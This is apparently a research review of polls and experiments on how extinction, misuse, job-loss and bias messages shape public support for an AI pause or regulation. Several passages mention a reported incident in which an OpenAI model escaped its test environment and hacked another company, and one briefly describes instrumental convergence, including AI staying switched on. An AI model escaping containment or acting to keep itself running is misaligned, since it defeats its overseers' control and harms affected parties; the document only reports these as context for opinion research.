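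The fearful article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it extremely low.

Roniger then asked about a six-month pause and a federal regulator, borrowing both questions from Elsey and Moss.

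The fearful article raised support for a pause the most. People who felt more afraid while reading were more likely to support a pause, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to. All three articles raised support for regulation above the control group's level. Average support for regulation was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles were not statistically significant, so its lead may be due to chance. Roniger's summary ranks the groups on these policies but doesn't give the size of the gaps. With about 300 people in each group, a difference on a yes-or-no question with evenly split opinion would have to be at least about 8 percentage points to be statistically significant.

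Fear was also associated with more support for regulation. The hopeful article produced less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by persuading readers that regulation would work. Readers also found it more credible.

If Roniger is right, people's choice between halting and regulating AI depends both on how frightened they are and on whether they expect regulation to work. Frightened people who think nobody can control advanced AI have little to ask for except a halt. This may help explain why the AI Policy Institute's guardrails, which sounded as if they would work, did so well against a ban. Campaigners for a halt may therefore gain more by arguing that safeguards will fail than by making extinction sound more likely.

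This evidence has several limitations. Roniger assigned the articles at random but could not assign the emotions, so people who became afraid may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their views on a pause. There was only one article for each tone, and Roniger acknowledges that the three differed in other respects. The hopeful article also contained information about solutions, which could have raised support for regulation without making anyone feel hopeful. Participants rated the two policies separately instead of choosing between them. Roniger considers it hard to base firm recommendations on this study alone.

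Focus groups have produced similar results on regulation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes groups in July and August 2026 whose members registered their reactions to scripts about AI. In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The scripts in that round did not convince conservatives that such catastrophes were plausible. Before the second round, Engagious added an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified by it, and they stopped treating the future risks as fearmongering.

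Engagious rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole change. The sessions were also designed to find a persuasive case for guardrails, and the six policies did not include a halt to development. Still, if people already supported regulation without fearing catastrophe, frightening them has less room to raise support for regulation than it might for a halt.

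### Do newcomers move most?

If first exposure has a special effect, people who know little about the argument should change their minds more than people who know it well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports this pattern at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

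Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Previous familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
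|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it means almost nothing, but the pattern in the rest of the table is stronger. All nine newcomers who changed their estimates raised them. If newcomers had simply answered less consistently, some of the nine should have lowered theirs. The experts also had room to raise their estimates, because people at every level of familiarity started with similar ones.

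However, if the argument raises a newcomer's estimate by 12 points, people who had already heard it many times should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they did not. Perhaps the effect had worn off, or they had since met good counterarguments. Or perhaps newcomers who choose to attend a talk with that title are already unusually worried. The newcomers' starting estimates averaged about 50%, whereas the people AI Impacts polled had averaged 24% on a similar question.

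Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, which could have produced some of the pattern. Attendees who were shaken by the talk might have felt afterward that they had known little, while those who were unmoved might have decided that they had heard it all before. The event was also a first exposure in the strict sense for only one of the 89, who had heard nothing at all about the argument.

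The study had no control group, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, although anonymous voting should have reduced it. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who left early were less impressed, the matched sample overstates the effect. The survey also had no question about halting or regulating AI, only one about whether reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. Agreement with that rose from 93% to 96%.

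Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and professionals. Field randomly assigned them to read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The warnings produced no statistically significant change in these ratings.

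Field's experts hardly seemed to change their views, while newcomers changed theirs a lot, but the study was too small to show a real difference, and the experts may have moved as much as ordinary people do. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. Answers to the statements typically varied by about 1.2 points on the five-point scale, so the final averages of two groups that small would have to differ by about 0.7 points to be distinguishable from chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading would lower that threshold, though probably not to the quarter of a point that Hoes and Gilardi found in the general public.

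The argument was also new to many of these experts. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. If people are persuadable because an argument is unfamiliar, many of these experts should have changed their views. Knowing how AI works may make people harder to persuade even when the argument is new, but the study is too small to establish that.

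Field found that experts who were less familiar with concepts such as instrumental convergence were less worried, and suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The correlation was weak, at about 0.2 for instrumental convergence, and the causation could run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

People new to the argument therefore plausibly change their views the most, but the evidence for this comes largely from 15 people at one talk. None of these studies compared support for a halt between newcomers and people who already knew the argument.

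### What a sound experiment would need

Such an experiment would have to measure familiarity before anyone saw a message, and preferably not just by asking people how much they knew. The Observatory's open question about causes of extinction is useful because it doesn't mention AI. A few questions about the argument could then separate people who had never heard it from those who had heard it and forgotten or rejected it. Researchers would need to ask these questions in an earlier survey, mixed with questions on other subjects, so that participants didn't guess the experiment's purpose.

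Within each level of familiarity, researchers should randomly assign people to read either a message about extinction or an equally long text about something harmless, such as AI in music. The extinction message should come in several versions by different writers, so that the result doesn't depend on one good article. Some versions should only describe the danger, while others should also recommend halting or regulating AI. This would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the recommendation, which the CNN and CNBC items combined. Another group should read the message together with a rebuttal.

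Afterwards, all participants should estimate the risk and then choose between a halt and regulation, with both described equally favourably. They should also say whether they expect regulation to work, because Roniger's results suggest that this belief may determine which policy a frightened person prefers. Including a question about an unrelated policy would help detect people who agree with everything.

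Studying first exposure requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point rise in support for a halt, when support is near half, researchers need about 1,600 people who read the message and as many who don't. Testing whether the message moves newcomers 5 points more than people who already know the argument takes about 12,500 people in total, if half are newcomers. Newcomers will also become harder to find as more people hear about the risk, so the time for such studies is limited.

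## Do extinction, misuse and job-loss messages work differently?

Campaigners who want AI halted or regulated can warn about extinction, but they can also warn that AI will take people's jobs, that it will harm children who confide in chatbots, or that terrorists will misuse it to build weapons. Some strategists now argue that these other messages work better. They have fairly good evidence that warning about extinction is a poor way to get the general public to act, but hardly any that another message does more to raise support for a halt, or even for regulation.

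### Eighteen messages in competition

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (mainly human extinction). In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would do most to get them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

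They used a technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff:

1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and chooses the most compelling and the least compelling.
2. The respondent repeats this with new sets until they have answered 15 questions, by which point they have seen each message about three times.
3. The researchers combine everyone's choices into a score for each message, then average the scores by theme.

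Each answer settles five of the six possible comparisons between the four messages. If someone picks the message about jobs as the most compelling and the one about extinction as the least, the only thing left unknown is how they would rank the messages about children and weapons against each other.

Suppose 100 people see those four messages and choose as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
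|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

A message's score is the number of "most" choices minus the number of "least" choices, divided by the number of people who saw the message. Researchers often fit a statistical model instead of counting, but the idea is the same. The method stops people from rating everything highly, as they tend to do when they score messages one at a time.

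In the real survey, jobs ranked first among the six themes, children second, weapons of mass destruction in the middle and extinction last. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

More than 1,000 people answered 15 questions each, so extinction's last place probably wasn't due to chance in who took part. The choice of messages is a bigger worry, because each theme had only three. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so badly that without it the theme would have scored about zero, which is average. Three better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the persuasive tactic.

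### A ranking has no baseline

MaxDiff compares messages with each other, so it can't establish Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Every "most" choice comes with a "least" choice, so the scores in the example would add up to zero however persuasive the messages were. If the jobs message got 30 people in 100 to sign a petition and the extinction message got 20, people might rank them the same way as if the numbers were 3 and 2. A negative score also doesn't mean that a message puts people off.

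The ranking is still useful to a campaigner who has room for one message on a leaflet. But respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and people can misjudge what influences them, as AI Impacts' sham argument about music showed. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups also cast some doubt on the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

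Average appeal may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a movement needs a small number of very committed people, and a message that doesn't move most of the public could still recruit them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act. They may be right to regard its members as unusual, but the same is true of the people who start most movements.

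Respondents also never said whether they wanted AI halted or regulated. Someone could find the jobs messages the most compelling and want neither.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for audiences that will respond to warnings about AI, and a third works for Blue State, a campaign agency. The researchers presumably want campaigns to take their advice. But they also consider extinction a serious risk, so its low ranking was not obviously convenient for them.

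A British trial supports Trippenbach and colleagues on extinction. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran the randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the results. On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The trial did not cover harm to children from AI companions, and Trippenbach and colleagues had no environmental theme, so neither ranking can identify the best message overall.

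More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is much better evidence of willingness to act than a survey answer. The post doesn't break that figure down by theme, and because the petition was for regulation, the signatures don't measure support for a halt. In its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

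### Is death the problem, or abstraction?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction does badly:

- People avoid thinking about their own death, and defend themselves against reminders of it by clinging to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
- People engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

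They took all three from research on other subjects and acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

The explanation about death is the weakest. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people talking about children kept returning to teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Those stories gripped people even though they were about death. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also changed opinion despite showing death on an enormous scale. The researchers attribute the film's success to many viewers' memories of the Second World War. That is a good answer, but it relies on familiarity, which suggests that messages about extinction fail mainly because they are abstract.

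If so, extinction messages may be getting stronger. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote before an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked another company, an incident that horrified Engagious' focus groups. In September 2026, after further warnings about rogue AI agents, 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These respondents are not obviously shutting out the thought to protect themselves, although people can express concern in a poll without having to act on it.

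Engagious combines the themes into one story. Its recommended script for promoting guardrails starts with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turns to the escaped model and ends with future catastrophes. A campaign that follows this advice can use both extinction and jobs, but the dial tests measured people's reactions to the script, not their choice of policy.

### Which fears crowd out others?

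Some critics object that extinction warnings might distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing racial bias. Hoes and Gilardi tested this between February and June 2024, in the three experiments that found extinction headlines slightly raised perceived risk. They showed other randomly chosen groups headlines about immediate harms or about AI's benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

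If extinction stories were a distraction, people who read them should have rated immediate harms as less serious. The results were mixed, but they did not show this consistently:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, first experiment (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them, third experiment (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
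| Likelihood, second experiment (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, third experiment (1–10) | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happened, second experiment (1–10) | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact if they happened, third experiment (1–10) | +0.11 | No |

The correction accounts for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance, some of which would have looked significant by luck. Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction theory, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

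Participants thought AI was much more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally if each occurred. Taken literally, this would mean that an existential catastrophe is no worse than biased software and fake news. Perhaps people marked everything bad near the top of the scale, or perhaps they weren't really imagining the catastrophe, which would fit the idea that extinction is too abstract.

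Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition on responsible AI development and, in one experiment, for AI policies. The main article gives results only for the risk ratings, so it doesn't show whether the headlines affected support for the petition or the policies.

Conversely, messages about present harms may distract people from existential threats. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and has no human-like awareness. In focus groups and interviews, this definition seemed to reassure people who had argued that AI might one day take over. Examples of biased AI in policing, healthcare and child welfare also moved the conversation from existential threats to preventing harm. The institute, a think tank that advises campaigners on communication, counts these changes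 as a success because it regards the existential fears as a misconception.

This could be a problem for Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy. They hope that anger about nearer harms will lead to regulation, such as safety testing, independent audits, liability and transparency rules, that would also help prevent catastrophes. If messages about bias make AI seem like an ordinary tool, they might build support for such rules while weakening the fear that was associated with support for a pause in Roniger's experiment. But people were reassured mostly by the definition, which a campaign about lost jobs needn't include. The focus groups also had only 36 members and met in August 2023, when AI systems that act on their own were much less familiar.

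The FrameWorks Institute ran three survey experiments with 7,867 people between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read either a short message about AI and bias or no message. The effects on beliefs were modest. A message comparing AI to an echo of society's biases made little difference to agreement that biased AI causes harm. When the message tied those biases to powerful people, agreement was 6.5% higher than in the control group.

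In its early experiments, the institute also asked how much people supported halting AI's use and development by existing companies until an independent ethical assessment was complete. Research on this subject otherwise lacks randomised experiments that ask about a moratorium. The charts in the institute's methods supplement cover beliefs about bias and human involvement but omit the question on halting. The institute had replaced that question by the time it ran the final experiment.

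### Bad news about AI in general

An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 came closer to measuring policy views. In May 2024, the researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 Americans to read a mock news article on AI's benefits, a similar article on its risks, or only a one-sentence definition of AI. Both articles were about 400 words long and covered the same subjects, including jobs, healthcare, public safety and education. The article on risks warned, for example, that students might stop learning to write.

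| Outcome (seven-point scales) | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on jobs, health and daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for further development | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

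Bad news had roughly twice the effect of good news on expectations. Bad news also reduced support for developing AI about three times as much as it raised support for regulation. Most people may have favoured regulation already, which would leave little room for an increase.

The fall in support for development is the closest result here to an effect on support for a halt, but a person who moves from "strongly support" to "somewhat support" still doesn't want development stopped. The paper also reports identical figures, +0.24 and −0.67, for support for development and for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. That may be a coincidence, but one pair could be a misprint.

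The groups were also uneven in size, with 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the others. This may be because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that didn't apply to the control group. If impatient people think differently about AI, the groups were no longer fully comparable. Each article also raised several subjects at once, so we can't tell whether the warning about jobs, surveillance or schools caused any effect.

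### People using AI to do harm

Misuse worries more Americans than rogue AI does. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans in September 2026 which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

In principle, this should favour regulation over a halt. Rules about who can use a powerful model, and for what, are a natural response to misuse, whereas a halt to development would leave criminals with the models that already exist. But if nobody can control a more powerful AI, the obvious remedy is not to build it. Worry about misuse by a foreign government could even strengthen the argument for racing China. This is only reasoning about what people ought to conclude, though. Quinnipiac's forced-choice question offered respondents two fears, so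 their answers to it don't show which policy they would prefer.

The FrameWorks Institute suspects that worry about misuse weakens support for regulation too. People who see AI as a neutral tool blame the "bad actors" who use it, and so see less need for government to regulate the industry that makes it. The institute inferred this from studying how people reason about technology, and did not test a message about misuse.

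The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions from June 2026 suggest that the effect is weak, at least once people have a description of a rule. Respondents chose between guardrails, which covered bioweapons, and "no regulation", which made users responsible for all illegal activity. Someone who blames bad actors should want the second option, but hardly anyone chose it.

Experiments have not isolated misuse either. Roniger's articles described misuse and loss of control together, so either one could have caused the articles' effects on support for a pause and a regulator. In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, the theme closest to misuse was weapons of mass destruction. It ranked in the middle, but the ranking measured only how likely people thought they were to act.

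### Losing jobs, and what people want done about it

There is more research on job loss and policy, but most of it concerns policies other than halting or regulating AI. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs from software engineering to nursing, and that the technology would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group got no date. Participants then rated their worry about losing jobs and their support for several policies, including limits on automation.

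Menon and Zhang expected the early dates to make people demand action. ScienceBlog reports that readers came to expect automation slightly sooner, but their support for the policies barely changed. The 2060 forecast worried readers more than the nearer ones did, possibly because they found it easier to believe. That would be consistent with Trippenbach and colleagues' point about exponential growth.

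This result is a reason not to assume that the top-ranked message in a MaxDiff test will change policy preferences. It doesn't prove that job-loss messages fail, because Menon and Zhang varied the date of the threat and not its subject. A text about jobs might still raise support for limits on automation more than a text about something else would. Such limits are regulation rather than a halt, since they restrict how employers use AI but leave companies free to develop it.

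People who fear for their jobs can support many remedies, such as retraining, a basic income or higher taxes on the owners of AI, and most of these let development continue. Researchers have tended to ask about such remedies. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, the registration of a video experiment planned for June 2026, lists support for AI regulation among its main outcomes, alongside redistribution and the taxation of capital. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) investigated why AI has not polarised voters by surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and examined what respondents knew about automation and what economic effects they expected.

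Someone who learns that AI may kill everyone has fewer remedies to choose from than someone who learns about misuse or job loss. Extinction messages could therefore be worse at getting people to act but better at making them want a halt. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to read about extinction, misuse or job loss, then asking them to choose between a halt and regulation. None of these researchers has reported such a comparison.

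### Known and unknown effects, by theme

"Unknown" marks effects that none of these studies reported. The last column mostly compares messages with one another, so a high rank there doesn't show that a message made anyone more willing to act than seeing no message would have.

| Theme | Concern | Support for regulation | Support for a halt | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Small rise in perceived risk in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments | Rose in Roniger's experiment, which also mentioned misuse | Rose most after Roniger's fearful article; up 15 points for a pause in the Existential Risk Observatory's study, without a control group | Last in the American and British rankings |
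| Misuse | Effect unknown, though more people worry about it than about autonomous AI | Unknown | Unknown | Middle of the American ranking, for weapons of mass destruction |
| Job loss | Nearer dates did not increase worry in Menon and Zhang's experiment | Nearer dates barely changed support for limits on automation | Unknown | First in the American ranking; well behind the environment in the British one |
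| Harm to children | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Second in the American ranking |
| Bias | Modest rise in the belief that biased AI causes harm, in the FrameWorks Institute's experiments | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Several everyday risks together | Large rise in negative expectations | Small rise | Unknown, though support for development fell | Unknown |

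## Does it matter which question or argument comes first?

Most experiments on AI messages show people one text and ask for their views straight away. Outside an experiment, a voter may hear that AI could kill everyone and then, a minute or a month later, that a halt would let China take the lead. Psychologists call it primacy when the first argument has more influence and recency when the latest one does. Which effect occurs seems to depend on how much time passes between the arguments and whether the listener has already made up their mind. The order of questions in a survey can also affect people's answers, even when the survey presents no arguments.

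### Asking about extinction first

The Cold War experiment on communist reporters tested the effect of question order. People who had just said that Russia should admit American reporters found it hard to say that the United States should refuse communist ones.

Asking about extinction first could raise support for a halt in a similar way. The question brings the danger to mind just before respondents give an opinion on policy, and those who have just said extinction is likely may want their next answer to be consistent.

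But a wish to be consistent can also lower support. By Elsey and Moss's estimate, about nine in ten people would rate AI as less than moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. If a pollster asks about that first, some of them may then feel that a halt would be excessive. People who have first rated the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic may also find AI mild by comparison. An early extinction question might therefore widen the gap in support between worried and unworried people without changing total support much.

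AI surveys that randomise the order of such questions are hard to find. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critical review of public surveys on AI, lists order effects among the method's known weaknesses, but pollsters rarely seem to measure them.

The closest thing to a test dates from April 2023. In one poll, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. YouGov then repeated the question in a revised questionnaire that also asked about the end of humanity from any cause, and the total was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. Concern about extinction evidently didn't depend much on the original questionnaire. However, these were separate polls that differed in several ways, and stable concern doesn't show that support for a pause would have been equally stable.

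Many questionnaires put questions about AI's risks before questions about policy. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international survey experiment, respondents first said whether AI was an opportunity or a risk, then how predictable its consequences were, and then whether it required regulation. Someone who has just described AI as risky and unpredictable has had two prompts to agree that it requires regulation. The AI Policy Institute likewise asked many questions about AI's dangers before asking respondents to choose between a ban and guardrails. Balara notes that Fox News attaches a warning to its polls that question order can influence results, in addition to the margin of error.

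Testing for an order effect would cost little. A pollster with 2,000 respondents could ask a random half about a halt before mentioning extinction, and the other half afterwards. A difference of at least about 4.4 points between the halves would be statistically significant.

### Opposing arguments in one sitting

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave adults and college students arguments about limiting urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some people heard one side and others heard both, and the arguments also varied in strength and in how often people heard them. Strong opposing arguments tended to cancel each other out. The quality of an argument mattered more than repetition, so repeating a weak argument could not make up for its weakness.

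The closest experiment on AI itself dates from March 2020, before ChatGPT's release. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some also read a sentence about its benefits, such as making people safer, and others read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences in random order.

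| Sentence shown | People | Average support for AI (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 469 | 2.50 |
| Benefits | 504 | 2.59 |
| Dangers | 490 | 2.41 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 |

People who read both sentences answered much like those who read neither, as we would expect if the arguments cancelled out. But there was little effect to cancel, since neither sentence alone made a statistically significant difference compared with the control group. Only the difference between the benefits group and the dangers group was statistically significant.

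The average for people who read both sentences also combines the two orders, so it can't show whether the first or second sentence had more influence. About 236 people would have read the sentences in each order. With groups of that size, the two averages would have to differ by roughly 0.16 points to be statistically significant, and that is nearly as large as the gap between people who read only about benefits and people who read only about dangers.

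The support score in this experiment averages three answers, on developing AI, on publicly funding AI research, and on "banning artificial intelligence altogether" (reverse-scored). Such a ban would go much further than a halt to more powerful systems, and we can't tell from the combined score whether opinion on it changed.

Pictures shown with an argument also made some difference when Bingaman and colleagues randomly added them to the text. Pictures alone had no clear effect, but support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw menacing film AIs such as the Terminator with the sentence about dangers, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Siri and an Amazon smart speaker with the sentence about benefits. Some people may think of frightening images without being shown any. After hearing about the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, some Engagious participants brought up *The Terminator*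 and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, although the script included an acknowledgment that the risks sounded like Hollywood.

Opposing arguments don't always cancel each other out. In a small AI Impacts poll that included counterarguments, most people who changed their estimates of the risk from AI lowered them. The counterarguments always came last, so their position as well as their content may have influenced people.

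Campaign advisers nevertheless give firm advice about order. Engagious recommends starting with present harms. Its theory is that a speaker who first agrees with listeners about jobs and children will have enough credibility to bring up catastrophe. Its researchers held this theory before they began, and they didn't compare their script with one that opened with catastrophe. The script improved when they replaced warnings from Elon Musk and other company leaders with the story of the escaped model. That supports using a concrete example, but it isn't evidence for any particular order.

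### Arguments heard weeks apart

People seldom hear opposing arguments about AI policy at the same time. A senator may warn about AI in September, and an industry group may run opposing advertisements in October.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman tested how the time between opposing arguments changes their effect. One of their two experiments concerned the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law that people can judge by its value against terrorism or its harm to civil liberties. Opposing arguments cancelled each other out when people received them at the same time. But when days or weeks separated the arguments, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

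People who processed the arguments more deliberately had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard earlier. The usual explanation is that these people judge each argument as they hear it and remember the judgement even after they forget the reasons. Others form an opinion only when asked, using what they can recall, which is mostly recent.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a warning about extinction raises support for a halt by 10 points, an argument about China lowers it by 10, and half of either effect disappears within three weeks. Suppose also that people who make up their minds immediately keep all of the first effect, and that an opposing argument three weeks later moves them only half as much as usual.

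| Sequence | Effect on most people | Effect on people who made up their minds at once |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the same day | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Warning, then China three weeks later | 5 − 10 = −5 | 10 − 5 = +5 |
| China, then warning three weeks later | −5 + 10 = +5 | −10 + 5 = −5 |

Everyone in the last two rows has heard the same two arguments, but support for a halt differs by 10 points depending on the order. The order has opposite effects on the two kinds of people. If the public contained equal numbers of each, average support would be the same in all three rows, and a pollster would wrongly conclude that order didn't matter.

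Campaigners should therefore try to have the last word before a vote if most people hold loose opinions about AI, but to speak first if many people decide on first hearing. Repetition may not make up for poor timing. In one framing experiment with 1,324 participants, hearing the same frame repeatedly did not systematically strengthen its effect.

### First opinions about genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes

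James Druckman and Toby Bolsen studied how people form opinions about unfamiliar technologies in *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011). They asked about genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, microscopic tubes of carbon that might make clean energy cheaper but might also harm health. They questioned voters leaving polling places in the Chicago area on election day 2008, randomly varying the arguments and facts each person received, and later surveyed some of them again.

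When people first heard an argument, adding factual evidence did little to make it more persuasive. Facts also influenced their opinions no more than background factors such as their values did.

The second survey is more relevant to first exposure. By then, many people had an opinion and interpreted new facts in line with it, which researchers call motivated reasoning. Supporters of a technology thought favourable facts were stronger than unfavourable ones, and opponents thought the reverse. People also interpreted neutral facts as supporting what they already believed.

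This is the best evidence that a first encounter can have a lasting effect, because it suggests how a first impression could persist. For example, a person who first heard of AI as a mortal danger might take an ambiguous news story about a model ignoring an instruction as confirmation, while someone who first heard of it as a medical breakthrough might see an ordinary software fault.

However, the biased reading followed from people's first opinions, not necessarily from the first messages they heard. Someone who distrusts technology in general may dislike genetically modified food and dismiss reassuring facts about it, whichever argument they hear first. The first message has a lasting effect only to the extent that it created the opinion. Also, Druckman and Bolsen asked about support for the technologies, not about a halt to their development.

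The Harvard book talk provides a hint about whether newcomers to AI risk form firm opinions. Attendees estimated the probability of catastrophe and rated their confidence in that estimate from 1 to 5. Kestin and Soares found that average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most, by 0.8 points, among people with only a little previous familiarity. Attendees who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, though the correlation was weak (0.29).

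If that confidence lasts, some of these newcomers may resist later counterarguments. But 72% of attendees still left less than very confident, and the survey took place minutes after the event. Most of them may, like ordinary listeners, give more weight to whatever they hear next.

### Losing the race with China

The most common political objection to a halt is that China would continue while the United States stopped. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 report for the Center for the Governance of AI includes an experiment on the idea of an AI race, part of a survey of 2,000 American adults that YouGov conducted in June 2018. Some respondents read a nationalist message, others read about the risk of war or about humanity's common interests, and a control group read none of these. All of them then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate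 with China to avoid an arms race. The survey didn't ask about a halt, which was not yet under serious discussion, so its results can't show how a message about China affects support for one.

More recent polls have presented China as a reason against caution. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, the option for rapid development mentioned staying ahead of countries like China, but only 2 in 10 voters chose it. Balara reports that majorities in every group preferred caution, though men, Republicans, conservatives and people aged 65 or over were more likely than others to favor rapid development.

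According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most of the 2,299 registered voters in a March 2025 survey preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. That preference held across parties. Most of the same voters also supported keeping America's lead in AI and slowing China down. They may not believe they have to choose between safety and the lead, or they may want both but care more about safety. An earlier poll, which its sponsors shared with TIME, found majorities of both parties sceptical of racing ahead without domestic rules.

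The China argument did better in a survey by America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group. A plurality of respondents agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. The group says this threat can "soften support" for restrictions, but concedes that only a minority favours rapid development. Its question compared two safety risks, whereas Change Research set safety against competitiveness. People seem to find the China argument more persuasive when it presents China as a danger rather than a business rival.

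All of this concerns careful development or regulation. The argument about competition with China should do more damage to support for a halt, because regulated companies can still compete with Chinese ones. Someone who accepts a smaller lead in exchange for stricter rules may well refuse to give up the lead altogether. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's question might therefore have done considerably worse against no regulation if the question had mentioned China.

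Support for a halt may depend heavily on whether China would have to stop too. Some conservative men in Engagious' focus groups worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. The same people could therefore give very different answers when asked about an American halt and about a halt by treaty.

The timing of the China argument matters too. The Fox News question gave voters both arguments together, and opposing arguments tend to cancel when people hear them that way. If a president raised China weeks after a frightening AI incident, that argument would have an advantage with most listeners because they had heard it more recently. To measure this, researchers could give everyone a warning about extinction, give a random half the China argument two weeks later, and then ask both groups about a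 halt. A second version of the experiment would reverse the order of the arguments.

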